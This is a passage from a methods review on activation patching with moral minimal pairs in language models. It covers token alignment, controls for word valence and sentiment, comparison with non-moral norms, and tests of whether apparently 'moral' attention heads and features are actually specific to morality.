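However, adding up effects within a span can hide them. If a head moves the score by +0.3 at "face" and by −0.3 at "is", the sum is zero. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured how often this matters in GPT-2 small, on a task in which the model has to choose the right name to complete a sentence. They estimated the effect of each connection between components at each position, then ranked the connections both by the sum of these effects, which lets positive and negative values cancel, and by the sum of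 their absolute values. The two lists of the top 1% differed in 17.1% of their entries, compared with 3.9% for lists made by the same method from different subsets of the data. With absolute values, though, a connection with small effects at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

Haklay and colleagues assign each stretch of a prompt a role, such as "subject", and sum only within each role. This lets a researcher average pairs of different lengths, such as a ten-token pair about a playground and a fifteen-token pair about a diary. The two versions within a pair must still have the same length, because the method compares their vectors position by position.

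### Matching the edits across categories

Equal length within each pair is enough to map that pair. If a study compares moral pairs with pairs of another kind, the edits should also be similar in size and position. An edit to the first word can affect every later token, while an edit to the last word before the frame can affect only the few tokens that follow. If most moral pairs changed the opening verb and most etiquette pairs changed the ending, their maps would differ even in a model that processed morality and etiquette identically.

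Length matching was badly unbalanced in the original material of Liga and colleagues. The two versions had the same number of tokens in 64% of the moral pairs but in only 15% of the pairs about other norms. The average edit was 4.2 tokens long in the moral pairs and 7.7 in the 189 pairs they had added for the other norms. In 81% of those added pairs, the two versions shared no opening words, so they were closer to two separate sentences than to one edited sentence.

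For their new set, the researchers imposed the following conditions before running any model on the pairs:

- The two versions differ in one to three tokens.
- They have equal token counts in all three frames and under all three tokenizers (Llama-3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma), which cover the 14 models.
- The moral pairs and the pairs about other norms use the same four sentence templates in similar proportions. The edit falls on the first verb, on a function word, on an object or modifier, or on the purpose or reason at the end.

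The researchers then used a script to choose which pairs about other norms to send to the human annotators. It drew 5,000 random sets of 96 pairs and kept the set closest to the moral pairs in average length, edit size and edit position. In the final set, each template makes up 19 to 31% of each group. The matching appears to have worked, since the difference between moral and other norms changed only slightly when the researchers adjusted their main comparison statistically for template, token counts and the size of the behavioural gap. The matching did not include the 40 descriptive pairs, which are all noun phrases about a thing and share a single template.

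### A stricter rule for safety verdicts

Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, asked three vision-language models (Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B) whether an image and a question were safe in combination. One image shows a railing at the edge of a drop, paired with either "Can I stand behind the railing?" or "Can I stand beyond the railing?" Changing one word changes the verdict, as in a moral minimal pair, although the verdict concerns danger rather than wrongdoing.

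For token-by-token patching, the researchers required the two inputs to have the same length and to differ at exactly one position. They checked this separately for each model on the fully preprocessed input, including the instruction and the image. They also required the model to classify both versions correctly. This left 36, 32 and 26 of the 57 pairs for the three models. These counts combine both reasons for exclusion, so we can't tell from them how many pairs the token rule alone removed. The researchers still used the excluded pairs in analyses that involved only the final position.

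The results resemble those for short moral phrases. Patching the changed word recovered almost the whole difference in the early layers and almost nothing later, while patching the final position did the reverse. Averaged over pairs, patching the final position first recovered more than half the difference at layer 45 of 64 in Qwen, 19 of 28 in InternVL and 26 of 48 in Gemma, counting from zero. Patching positions between the changed word and the end had much smaller effects on average. But the researchers patched these positions one at a time, and they point out that the information could still be spread over several of them.

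A second set of 60 pairs kept the question fixed and changed the image. Two images of the same size produce the same grid of image tokens, so the positions align without having to select words. The final position crossed the halfway mark at layers 44, 18 and 26, almost exactly where it had with the one-word edits. This is fairly good evidence that the strict token rule didn't cause the late transition in the text pairs.

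Two versions can have aligned positions and still differ in places that were not meant to change. Only 14 of the 60 image pairs were identical outside the intended region, because the editing software had also altered other parts. Patching the intended region in early layers generally recovered less than the full difference, as one would expect if some of the difference lay elsewhere. A moral pair can have the same weakness if its two versions match in length but differ in several words and the researcher patches only one of those words.

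### Longer scenarios

These rules limit the edit, so the scenario can still be long. A 300-token story can meet the strictest of them if a friend reads a diary "with" permission in one version and "without" permission in the other, provided that each word is a single token. The existing datasets, however, contain only short, artificial phrases. "Mocking a crying child at the playground" has no history, no excuse and no second point of view, and Liga and colleagues list the shortness of their items among the study's limitations.

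Finding a single word that reverses the verdict on a long story is harder. A longer story contains more details that can affect the model's answer, so changing one word may produce only a small behavioural gap. Longer stories also need more patching runs. A full map of 300 tokens in a 34-layer model takes 10,200 runs in each direction. Tokens before the edit have identical vectors in both versions and can be left out, as Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues do. An edit at token 250 leaves 51 positions and 1,734 runs. If the edit is near the beginning, patching whole sentences at once makes more sense. This also helps if the information is spread thinly over many tokens.

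When the two versions are separate retellings of a story, their words don't line up one to one. Researchers can still patch the final position, as *Decoded but Unused* did with its dilemmas from fiction, or the tokens of an identical closing question, as Im and colleagues did. These patches can show at which layers the difference reaches the question, but not which sentence of the story it came from. To find the sentence, researchers could write several aligned pairs from one story, each changing a single word in a different sentence.

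Removing components that patching identified on short phrases can test whether they also matter for ordinary text. When Liga and colleagues averaged out the ten heads from their search, the difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable ETHICS scenarios fell by a median of 37 to 39%, depending on the prompt, against 1 to 3% for ten random heads. Heads found with short, constructed phrases therefore also matter for sentences the researchers didn't write. But single sentences are still very different from a full vignette, and the test doesn't show which tokens in a longer story matter for the verdict.

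## Keeping wording and sentiment the same

"Helping others is morally" and "Harming others is morally" differ in one word and call for opposite verdicts, and their tokens line up if the tokenizer keeps both verbs whole. But the better act also has the more pleasant word, as with "Comforting" and "Mocking", which makes the pair a poor one for finding where a verdict forms. Patching a head that responds only to the tone of words can have the same effect as patching one that evaluates the act. Adding more pairs of this kind doesn't help, because they all have the same fault.

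Parts of a model that seem to respond to morality may be responding to moral vocabulary. Liga and colleagues searched for parts that react more to moral pairs than to pairs about other norms, such as etiquette. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a model's internal vector as a weighted sum of learned components called features. Some of the features they found respond to words like "stealing", "torture" and "fraud", a few to abstract ideas such as injustice, and many to function words and punctuation. In 4 of 10 autoencoders, removing these features reduced the behavioural gap on moral pairs by 5 to 10%. These tests used pairs that were not used to select the features, and prompts without the word "morally". The researchers leave open whether the effect goes beyond how pleasant or unpleasant the moral words are (their valence).

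### The word, the sentence and the act

Pairs like "helping" and "harming" change three properties at once:

- **Word valence** is how pleasant or unpleasant a word is in isolation. "Tumour" is unpleasant, "sunshine" is pleasant, and "before" is neither.
- **Sentence sentiment** is the feeling that the whole sentence expresses. "The surgeon removed the tumour and the patient went home" contains an unpleasant word but is good news.
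- **Acceptability** is whether people judge the act permissible.

The pleasantness of a sentence's words, the sentiment of its meaning, and the morality of the act it describes can each change without the others. "The flood destroyed the village" has unpleasant words and a sad meaning but describes no act to judge. "The thief spent a delightful evening with the widow's savings" describes a wrong in a cheerful tone.

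A researcher can separate word valence from acceptability by crossing them, which means writing scenarios for all four combinations:

| | Acceptable act | Unacceptable act |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly pleasant words | Sharing a friend's happy news with her permission | Sharing a friend's happy news without her permission |
| Mostly unpleasant words | Stealing medicine for a dying child | Stealing medicine from a dying child |

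Comparisons within a row isolate the verdict best. The two thefts differ only in "for" and "from", and neither word is pleasant or unpleasant. An attention head that responds only to the tone of words has nearly the same output in both runs, so copying that output from one run to the other should change almost nothing.

Scenarios in the same column differ in tone but share a verdict. Comparing them shows how far the score moves when the words get darker but the act remains acceptable. The scenarios in this table differ too much for token-by-token patching down a column, but a researcher can still compare their verdict scores or patch the final position.

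Going from sharing happy news with permission to stealing from a dying child makes the words less pleasant and the act less acceptable, so this pair has the same flaw as the "helping" and "harming" pair. Going from sharing the news without permission to stealing for a dying child makes the words less pleasant but the act acceptable, so a head that responds to tone would push the score in the wrong direction.

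Some people would still condemn stealing for a dying child, so anyone using the theft row should check both the human ratings and the sign of the model's score.

### A crossed set in a single template

Token-by-token patching requires four versions that share a template. One way to get them is to let the verdict depend on a combination of two words:

| | the rescuers | the kidnappers |
|---|---|---|
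| Helping | acceptable | unacceptable |
| Hindering | unacceptable | acceptable |

Each word occurs in one acceptable act and one unacceptable act, so no single word predicts the verdict. "Hindering the kidnappers" combines two unpleasant words in an act that most people would praise.

Now copy a head's output from the "Helping" run into the "Hindering" run, once with the rescuers and once with the kidnappers. Call the two changes in score e_R and e_K. A head that follows the tone of the verb raises the score both times. A head that carries the verdict raises it with the rescuers and lowers it with the kidnappers. Simple arithmetic separates these two patterns:

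tone part = (e_R + e_K) / 2

verdict part = (e_R − e_K) / 2

Suppose one head gives +0.50 and −0.30. Its tone part is 0.10 and its verdict part is 0.40. Another head gives +0.35 and +0.25, so its tone part is 0.30 and its verdict part only 0.05. If we had tested only the rescuers, both heads would have looked like promising places to look for a moral verdict.

The meaning of the verdict part depends on where the patch is applied. The vector at "Helping" is identical whether rescuers or kidnappers follow, since it can't contain information from later tokens. Copying it still moves the score in opposite directions in the two cases, because later parts of the model combine the verb with its object. A large verdict part at the verb therefore shows only that the score depends on the verb. At the final position, the vector can contain the combined result, but it may instead hold the two words separately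 for later layers to combine.

### Edits with words that have no tone

Another approach is to leave every emotional word alone and edit a word such as "before", "without" or "two". Take this pair:

- Telling a patient the risks before the operation is morally
- Telling a patient the risks after the operation is morally

"Before" and "after" are about equally neutral words, but warning a patient after an operation is worse than warning them before it because they can no longer refuse. A model can only reach that judgment by relating the order of events to the purpose of the warning. Numbers can work the same way, as in "Billing eight hours for eight hours of work" and "Billing eight hours for two hours of work".

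Such words are not perfectly neutral. "Without" often introduces something that is missing, so a model may have learned a faint negative association with it. If "with" always marks the acceptable version, the original problem returns in a weaker form. Adding pairs that go the other way, such as "Visiting a hospital ward without a fever" against "Visiting a hospital ward with a fever", corrects this. When each word marks the acceptable version in half of the pairs, a component that responds only to "without" contributes effects of opposite sign, which cancel in the average.

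In the main set of Liga and colleagues, between 15 and 25 of the 80 moral pairs change a function word. The researchers also built a separate set of 73 pairs, different from the 73 moral pairs on which they first located their attention heads. In the separate set, only a word without valence changes, such as a number or "with" and "without". Language models rather than people checked these pairs. The models had passed a test against the human annotators but were more lenient, so people might have rejected a few of the pairs.

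The researchers used this set to test a finding about single neurons, the units inside the MLP blocks. They had selected the 25 neurons in each layer that most strongly separated moral pairs from pairs about other norms, then replaced those neurons' activity with its average. In four Llama models, on prompts without "morally", this reduced the gap on new moral pairs by 5 to 9% and barely affected other pairs. The neurons might have been responding to edits such as "comforting" and "mocking". But on the 73 pairs with neutral edits, the effect remained in two Llama models, so the edited words can't fully explain it in those two.

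The result is modest because the neurons account for a small part of the verdict, and the other words in the phrase can still influence the model after a neutral edit. "Stealing medicine for a dying child" and its counterpart with "from" both contain "stealing" and "dying", and a component could react to how "for" or "from" combines with those words. The researchers also removed the same neurons on pairs about harm to others and pairs about the same harm to oneself. The gap fell for both kinds of pair, which suggests that the neurons respond more to the situation described than to the moral standard.

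### Measuring the valence that remains

Most sets will contain pairs whose edited words differ somewhat in tone, so it is worth measuring the difference. The simplest way is to run the edited words alone in the frame:

leftover valence = score("Helping is") − score("Harming is")

If the leftover valence is 0.6 and the gap for the whole pair is 0.7, the verb alone could explain most of the gap. If "Before is" and "After is" differ by only 0.02, the tone of the edit explains very little. Fragments like "Before is" rarely lead to an evaluative word, so log-odds are a better measure than a difference in probability.

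This measure is flawed for verbs that name wrongs. "Stealing is" already describes an act, so a low score may reflect a judgment of theft as well as the unpleasantness of the word. Asking people how pleasant they find the word would not fix this, because their disapproval of theft probably affects their answer too. The measure is easier to interpret for words such as "tumour" or "before", which do not name an act.

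Researchers can also score the sentiment of the whole sentence, either with a sentiment classifier or by asking people how positive its tone is. They should keep this score separate from the score for the edited words. For the two medicine thefts, the edited words should score about the same, but the sentence with "from" will probably score as more negative. This is expected when a pair changes the act without changing the emotional vocabulary.

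Leftover valence can then go into the analysis. For pair *i*, let e_i be the effect of a patch and v_i the leftover valence, then fit

e_i = b + c × v_i + error

Here, b estimates the effect for a pair whose edited words are equally pleasant, and c measures how much the effect grows with the difference in tone. This works only if the set contains pairs with v_i near zero, and preferably some in which the acceptable version has the less pleasant words. If all the pairs resemble "helping" and "harming", acceptability and tone always change together, and b is an extrapolation from data that can't separate their effects.

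Liga and colleagues adjusted for word valence when they studied a temporary drop in the verdict score in late layers. On prompts without "morally", this drop was larger for moral pairs than for pairs about other norms in most of the larger models. They ran the words of each phrase alone and found that the acceptable versions of their moral pairs contained more negative words, because these versions describe people stealing medicine or facing death. Adjusting for the most negative word in each phrase removed about half of the difference between the two kinds of pair. Word valence explained the difference in four models, the results were inconclusive for seven, and a clear moral difference remained only in Qwen2.5-7B.

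Other evidence from the same study counts against a purely lexical explanation. Within each kind of pair, phrases with more negative words did not consistently show a larger drop. The adjustment therefore makes the moral interpretation much less secure, but it does not establish the lexical explanation.

### Fixing the emotional vocabulary of longer texts

Matching single words is impractical when the two versions retell a whole event. In one dilemma from *Decoded but Unused*, a servant dies holding a door shut. The sympathetic version is about his loyalty, and the condemning version is about the people who used him and left him there. The two versions differ in the facts they include, their emotional words and their tone.

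The researchers wrote a control set of ten dilemmas with the same length, register and emotional vocabulary in both tellings. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-4B, the score was higher after the sympathetic telling in all ten dilemmas, by an average of 10.78 logits. On the full set of 100, the average shift was 12.18 logits and 83% of the shifts were positive. Emotional words alone are therefore unlikely to explain the shift in this model.

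Ten items can't support much more than that. The reported p-value of 0.0016 comes from a test that randomly reverses the signs of the ten shifts and counts how often the average is at least as extreme as the observed one. When all ten shifts have the same sign, the exact two-sided value is always 2/1,024, or about 0.002, whether the average shift is 10 logits or 1. Ten positive shifts out of ten are also compatible with a true rate of about 70%. The average size of the shift is also uncertain because shifts vary greatly between dilemmas. In the full set, the median was only 6.83, so a few very large shifts pull up the average.

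The bigger limitation for localisation is that the paper reports no patching on the control set. The recovery of 0.885 at layer 20 comes from the full set, where tone and vocabulary vary freely. The model's answer could shift by a similar amount on the controlled dilemmas but depend on other layers.

The same paper tests sentiment separately, using 30 pairs of positive and negative descriptions of food, music, places and weather. For each pair, the researchers measured the difference in the model's internal activations. They then calculated the cosine between this difference and the direction that favours "Yes" over "No", where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. At layer 25, the cosine was 0.31 for the moral dilemmas and 0.02 for the descriptions. The cosine for the descriptions was still about zero when the prompt asked whether "these actions" were justified. It reached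 0.14 only at layer 32.

This is evidence against the idea that layer 25 responds to any cheerful text. But a glowing description of a soup contains no action, so its tone was unlikely to push the model towards "Yes". A harder test would use happy and sad stories about people in which nobody does anything wrong. The cosine also measures only the angle between the directions, so patching would be needed to test whether the model uses them.

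The full set has 17 exceptions, dilemmas in which the sympathetic telling received the lower score. In 15 of them, the wrongdoer tells the story in the first person. One narrator defends a weapon that will kill most of the world's population. These cases suggest that the model weighs the act separately from the tone, but they don't establish it, because the other telling often has a different narrator and includes different facts.

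### Crossing by question: conflict pairs

Crossing can also separate a verdict from the kind of reason a prompt mentions. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, published at the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling, Eugenie Shi asked whether models distinguish questions about rules from questions about outcomes. If most rule questions had described forbidden acts, a classifier could have recognised them by the prohibition. Her training set therefore contains 180 examples of each combination of question type and correct label, 720 in all. In Qwen2.5-7B, one direction in the residual stream correlated at 0.90 with question type and 0.03 with the label, while another correlated at 0.86 with the label and 0.02 with question type.

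Shi also wrote ten conflict pairs, in which two questions about the same scenario have opposite correct answers. In one pair, a doctor has a single dose of a rare medication. A 70-year-old who was first on the waiting list and a 10-year-old child both need it. In the first question, the first-come-first-served rule must be followed, and in the second, treating the child would save about 60 more years of life. Both ask whether it is acceptable to give the dose to the 70-year-old. The correct answer is "acceptable" for the first question and "unacceptable" for the second.

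Because the scenario and the act stay fixed, the valence of words like "rare" or "patient" can't explain a difference between the two answers. The questions are much less well matched. One mentions an obligation and the other a benefit, and each nearly states the expected answer. They also differ in length, so a researcher would have to rewrite them before patching between them token by token.

When Shi used the pairs for steering, adding the direction for question type raised accuracy on the rule questions from 4 to 7 out of 10. Accuracy on the outcome questions stayed at 8 out of 10, although the score rose by an average of 2.61 logits. She concludes that the direction does more than push every answer towards "acceptable". The medication example suggests a simpler explanation. If "acceptable" is usually correct for the rule questions, a general push would fix some wrong answers there, while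 confident "unacceptable" answers to the outcome questions could stay the same. Shi mentions this kind of ceiling effect, and the difference in accuracy gains comes from three changed answers.

Another result shows that balancing the labels doesn't balance the wording. On 32 newly written items, a classifier trained on the model's activations identified the type of question 59% of the time, while a simple list of keywords was right 75% of the time. The four combinations were also balanced only in total, not within each source dataset, so the style of a source partly revealed the answer. For moral pairs, the equivalent precaution is to fill all four cells of the crossing within every template.

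### Does matching sentiment remove the verdict?

Matching sentiment may also remove the moral difference under study, because condemning an act means evaluating it negatively. If a model represents "wrong" as a kind of "bad", two versions matched in every negative respect are also matched on wrongness. Patching between them would have no effect, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model has no internal moral verdict.

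The objection is correct about the sentiment of the whole sentence. "Stealing medicine from a dying child" is more negative than "Stealing medicine for a dying child" largely because the act is worse. Since sentiment depends partly on acceptability, adjusting for sentiment also removes some of the variation in acceptability. If the two are almost perfectly correlated across the set, a regression that includes both can't show which one a component tracks.

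One reply is that researchers should keep only the valence of the words the same and let the evaluation of the act vary. This works well for edits such as swapping "before" for "after". It also works for words that are unpleasant for reasons unrelated to anyone's conduct, such as "dying" or "tumour", because a writer can put them in both versions.

Replacing a loaded word with a neutral one works less well for "stealing", "betraying" or "mocking", which are unpleasant words largely because they name wrongs. Changing "stealing" to "taking", for example, also removes the information that the owner did not agree. A study restricted to neutral edits avoids this problem, but models may judge many everyday cases directly from verbs like "stealing", and the study would miss the components involved. Its results would apply to verdicts that depend on a combination of words, which may form in later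 layers than verdicts that depend on a single verb.

Some evidence suggests that condemnation overlaps with other negative evaluation in the models as well as in concept. Liga and colleagues wrote 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person but nobody's conduct is at issue, such as winning or losing a raffle. On prompts without "morally", the ten heads from their search accounted for the same share of the total effect on these pairs as on pairs that judge conduct by a non-moral norm (a ratio of 1.00, with a 95% interval from 0.92 to 1.09). With "morally", their share was about a tenth larger on the pairs about conduct. These heads respond to bad luck much as they respond to bad behaviour, so pairs that didn't differ at all in good and bad would probably hide them.

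The most defensible design matches the valence of the edited words where possible, lets the sentiment of the whole sentence vary, and reports pairs with neutral edits separately from pairs with evaluative verbs. If a component has a large effect on the pairs with evaluative verbs and none on the neutral pairs, it may respond only to vocabulary. If it affects both kinds of pair, that explanation is much less likely, but the component could still be responding to good and bad in general rather than to morality in particular.

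## Control pairs that separate a moral verdict from any other verdict

Suppose that copying one attention head's output changes the verdict on many pairs like "Telling a patient the risks before the operation is morally" and its counterpart with "after". The two versions have the same length and the edited words have no tone, so it is tempting to call this a moral head. But the prompt is about a moral matter, it invites a judgment of good or bad, and it contains the word "morally". The head could depend on any of these:

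- **Moral content.** The head carries the difference between the two versions only when the difference is a moral one, such as harm or consent.
- **Evaluation.** The head carries any difference between better and worse, including that between a polite act and a rude one.
- **The cue word.** The head carries the difference only when "morally" is in the prompt, whatever the phrase before it describes.

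A head that responded only to "morally" would have the same output in both runs, so patching wouldn't find it. The cue-word explanation is about heads that pass on information about the phrase only when "morally" is present, perhaps because they collect that information at the word's position.

Testing more moral pairs can't distinguish between these explanations, since all of them predict a large effect on every such pair. Labelling the components doesn't help either. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) identifies ethics-related neurons from automatically generated descriptions but leaves open whether those neurons influence the verdict.

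### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions when the pairs vary in subject and the frame appears both with and without the cue word. Evaluation needs two rows because an attention head could respond only to judgments of conduct, or to anything good or bad, such as a good or bad harvest.

| The head responds to | Moral pairs | Pairs about other norms | Pairs about things | Effect without "morally" |
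|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral content | large | small | small | remains |
| Conduct judged by any norm | large | large | small | remains |
| Anything good or bad | large | large | large | remains |
| The phrase, if "morally" is present | large | large | large | disappears |

A study that compares moral pairs only with neutral ones can't separate the effect of moral content from the effect of judging conduct, because either could produce a large effect on the moral pairs and a small one on the neutral pairs. Most of the earlier studies that Liga and colleagues review used neutral or immoral statements as the comparison.

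To fill in the whole table, they wrote pairs about four other norms and about things that are simply good or bad (descriptive pairs). Here is one of each, with the edited words in the last two columns:

| Kind of pair | Shared wording | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | … a crying child at the playground | Comforting | Mocking |
| Prudential (one's own interests) | … the tent before the first camping trip | Inspecting | Forgetting |
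| Etiquette | … the host when you arrive at a party | Greeting | Avoiding |
| Aesthetic | … the hedges in front of a historic mansion | Trimming | Hacking |
| Epistemic (quality of evidence) | … a surprising statistic before citing it | Verifying | Trusting |
| Descriptive | The harvest after a season of … | steady rain | severe drought |

Every phrase appears in the same three frames. The two main ones begin with the sentences about the sunny beach and the flat tyre and differ by one word, ending in "is morally" or just "is". The third ends in "is morally" and leaves out the opening sentences. Using the same frames for every phrase produces some strange prompts, such as one about whether a harvest is morally good, and reduces the number of usable pairs. With the cue word, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B distinguished the two versions clearly enough in only 18 of the 40 descriptive pairs.

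The 14 models are seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Before running any model on the new pairs, the researchers wrote down their hypotheses and how they would interpret each possible result. For each model they tested the ten heads that an earlier search had picked out as moral.

### Why almost every head looked moral at first

That search had compared moral pairs with 32 looser controls. One control contrasted summer and winter weather in Paris, ended in "is typically", and had its own answer words, such as "warm" and "cold". In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on the moral pairs than on these controls. The average effect across all heads was 2.25 times as large on the moral pairs.

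Some difference between the two sets of pairs probably raises the effect of nearly every head at once, since it would be odd if 86% of a model's heads specialised in morality. Liga and colleagues call this shared difference in effect the offset. To find its source, they used 81 control pairs about other norms that ended in "is morally" and had the same answer words as the moral pairs. With these controls, the ratio fell from 2.25 to 1.03. The pairs about other norms had an offset of 2.17 compared with the looser controls.

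Moral content therefore doesn't cause the offset. The looser controls differ from both other sets in frame, answer words and subject matter, and the experiment can't separate their effects on the offset.

Dividing each effect by the behavioural gap, as recovery does, would not have solved the problem. The looser controls and the pairs about other norms had the same average gap, 0.25, but the absolute effects of all heads on a pair added up to 1.6 for the controls and 3.4 for the other norms.

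### Comparing shares

The remedy is to ask how each pair's total effect is divided among the heads. Let e_ih be the change in the verdict score on pair *i* when the output of head *h* is copied from the better version into the worse one. Then

share_ih = |e_ih| / (|e_i1| + |e_i2| + … + |e_iH|)

where H is the number of heads in the model. The shares on each pair add up to 1. Here is an invented model with three heads:

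| Head | Moral pair: effect | Share | Weather pair: effect | Share | Etiquette pair: effect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.30 | 0.50 | +0.15 | 0.50 | +0.06 | 0.20 |
| B | −0.12 | 0.20 | −0.06 | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.40 |
| C | +0.18 | 0.30 | +0.09 | 0.30 | +0.12 | 0.40 |
| Sum of absolute effects | 0.60 | 1 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 1 |

Every head's effect is twice as large on the moral pair as on the weather pair, but each head's share is the same, so the difference is only an offset. The shares do differ between the moral and etiquette pairs. Head A's effect is five times as large on the moral pair and its share is 2.5 times as large, so its effect is still larger on the moral pair after the offset is removed.

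A head's share can change even when its effect doesn't. Head B has the same effect on the moral and etiquette pairs, but its share is half as large on the moral pair because head A accounts for more of the total. Shares also use absolute values, so they don't show that B works against the answer.

Most importantly, shares discard the overall size of the effects. If moral content doubled every head's effect, the shares would stay the same. This does not seem to have hidden anything in the new material, since with the cue word the raw effects were somewhat smaller on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms (a ratio of 0.76 for the ten selected heads and 0.73 for all heads).

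### The same heads for theft and for bad manners

For each model, Liga and colleagues divided the ten heads' average share on moral pairs by their average share on pairs about other norms, then took the geometric mean over the 14 models. A ratio of 1 means the heads' average share is the same on both kinds of pairs. They decided beforehand that a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 would be too close to 1 to call the heads specific to moral content.

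With "morally" in the prompt, the ratio was 1.00 (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without it, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), so the heads' share was slightly smaller on moral pairs. Heads for moral content should have had a ratio well above 1 in both frames. When the prompt kept "morally" but dropped the opening sentences, the ratio rose to 1.12 (95% interval 1.05 to 1.18). Replacing "morally" with "socially" still gave 1.08, so most of this small preference doesn't depend on a moral word.

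The cue-word explanation fails too. Without "morally", the ten heads still had four to five times the share of ten heads picked at random.

Changing the direction of the patch, the scoring formula, the set of heads or the kind of norm left the average ratio between 0.95 and 1.12 with the cue and between 0.86 and 1.03 without it. The evidence about individual models is weaker, since the interval lay entirely within the margin for only 8 of the 14 models with the cue and 5 without it. For the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the interval with the cue ran from 0.60 to 1.27, which rules out very little. But no model's interval lay entirely above the margin.

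The heads might respond only to conduct, or to anything good or bad. Their share was about a fifth larger on pairs about other norms than on descriptive pairs. This could reflect a preference for conduct, but the descriptive pairs were also all noun phrases about things, while the others described someone doing something. The 58 pairs about a person's good or bad luck, such as the raffle, separate these possibilities. Without "morally", the heads' share on luck matched their share on conduct and was 1.22 times their share on things (95% interval 1.11 to 1.32). With "morally", their share on luck was about halfway between the other two.

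Without the cue word, then, the heads respond even when there is no conduct to judge. The luck pairs use the same sentence templates as the conduct pairs, so it remains unclear whether the share is smaller for things because no person is present or because the phrase has a different form.

### What happens when the heads are removed

Copying a head's output can move the score even if the head isn't necessary for the verdict. Replacing the ten heads' outputs with their averages (mean-ablation) tests whether they are necessary. When the word "morally" was included, this removed a median of 28% of the behavioural gap on pairs about other norms, compared with the 23% already reported for moral pairs. Without the word, the medians were 21% for other norms and 18% for moral pairs. Ablating twenty random sets of ten heads removed about 1% on average, and in 10 of the 14 models the selected heads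 removed more of the moral gap than any random set did.

Averaging out the ten heads with the largest shares removed a median of 41% of the gap, so these heads are only part of what produces the verdict. In Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2B, averaging out some random sets of ten heads eliminated the gap, so the test provides little evidence about those two models.

All the main frames encourage an evaluative word, so the researchers repeated the removal with other prompts, scoring the first three by log-odds:

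| Prompt | Gap removed, moral pairs | Gap removed, other norms | Ten random heads | Models in which the ten heads beat every random set (moral, other norms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "[phrase] is" | 24% | 22% | 3% | 13, 12 |
| "[phrase] is socially" | 37% | 35% | 3–4% | 14, 12 |
| "Is the following good or bad?" | 30% | 35% | 3–4% | 11, 12 |
| Choice between options A and B | 24% | 21% | 5–7% | 6, 7 |

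On the ETHICS scenarios, the same removal cut the difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by more than a third, but the models still mostly ranked them correctly. In the prompts with "morally", the probability that a random acceptable scenario scored higher than a random unacceptable one fell only from 0.90 to 0.86. These scenarios all concern morality, so they can't show whether the heads are specific to it.

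The clearest limit on the result comes from a task in which the model sees both versions of a pair and completes "I choose Option" with a letter, so neither the prompt nor the answer needs an evaluative word. The models picked the better version in a median of 90% of pairs. But the ten heads were clearly more important than random ones in only about half of the models, and in two instruction-tuned models, removing them widened the gap. Some models may use these heads mainly to express a preference in words like "good" and "wrong", and form the preference by other means.

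### Heads that look specific because of how they were chosen

A search that keeps the best ten of several hundred heads favors heads that scored well by chance. If 500 heads had no real difference between moral and other pairs, some would still have larger shares on the moral pairs in any given set, and the search would pick those. Testing them on the same pairs would only reproduce the chance differences, so the result wouldn't be evidence that the heads respond differently to moral pairs.

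Measuring the chosen heads on new pairs removes this error, because the chance variation that helped select them does not carry over. In the trial with 81 pairs about other norms, the top head of Llama-3.2-1B had a share 2.43 times as large on moral pairs as on the others, but the search had chosen that head using the same moral pairs. On the new pairs with "morally", the ratio for the top heads of all 14 models was 1.12 (95% interval 0.98 to 1.26). Selection may not explain the whole drop, because the trial covered only one model and its pairs about other norms had longer edits than its moral pairs.

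Another bias remains even with fresh pairs. Any two sets of pairs divide their effects among the heads a little differently, if only because they are about different things. In the same trial, 210 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger share of the effect on the moral pairs. Heads chosen for their large effects on moral pairs will probably also have a larger share on fresh moral pairs than on etiquette pairs, and the reverse is probably true of heads chosen on etiquette pairs.

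To deal with this, Liga and colleagues also ran the selection in reverse. They first chose ten heads on half of the new moral pairs and calculated the ratio of moral to other shares on the remaining half. Then they chose ten heads on half of the pairs about other norms and calculated the ratio of other to moral shares. If moral heads exist, the first ratio should be larger than the second.

| Frame | Chosen on moral pairs: moral / other share | Chosen on other norms: other / moral share |
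|---|---|---|
| Opening sentences, "is morally" | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Opening sentences, "is" | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| "is morally" alone | 1.18 | 0.93 |

The values are averages over 200 random splits and the 14 models. A researcher who had used only the last frame might have reported a small set of moral heads, but the preference reverses without "morally" and almost vanishes with both that word and the opening sentences.

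The study also searched for moral heads directly, by selecting those whose share on moral pairs most exceeded their share on other pairs. On fresh pairs, these heads had ratios of 1.1 to 1.7 across models and frames. But the same procedure gave ratios of up to 1.6 for heads that favour other norms, and up to 1.7 for heads that separate two kinds of norm from the other two, such as manners and prudence from taste and evidence. The best candidates for moral heads are therefore no more specialised than heads selected for these other distinctions.

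### Dictionary features that follow the last word

Sparse autoencoders gave a different result. Each trained autoencoder contained between 37 and 222 features that changed more between the two versions of a moral pair than between those of a neutral pair. Far fewer features distinguished moral pairs from pairs about other norms. This suggests that most of these features encode judgment of conduct in general.

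The moral pairs and the pairs about other norms both ended in "is morally", however, while the neutral pairs mostly ended in "is typically". Liga and colleagues swapped the endings in Llama-3.2-1B and measured the average activation of 91 such features at the last token:

| Phrase | Last word | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | morally | 0.150 |
| Other norm | morally | 0.108 |
| Neutral | typically, or similar | 0.001 |
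| Neutral | morally | 0.096 |
| Moral | typically | 0.007 |

When a neutral phrase ends in "morally", it activates the features almost as much as a phrase about another norm does. Without that word, even a moral phrase barely activates them. The original search could not detect this because its neutral pairs ended in "typically". A feature that needs the word "morally" is inactive in both versions of such a pair, so its activation can't change between them, and the feature will seem selective for moral pairs.

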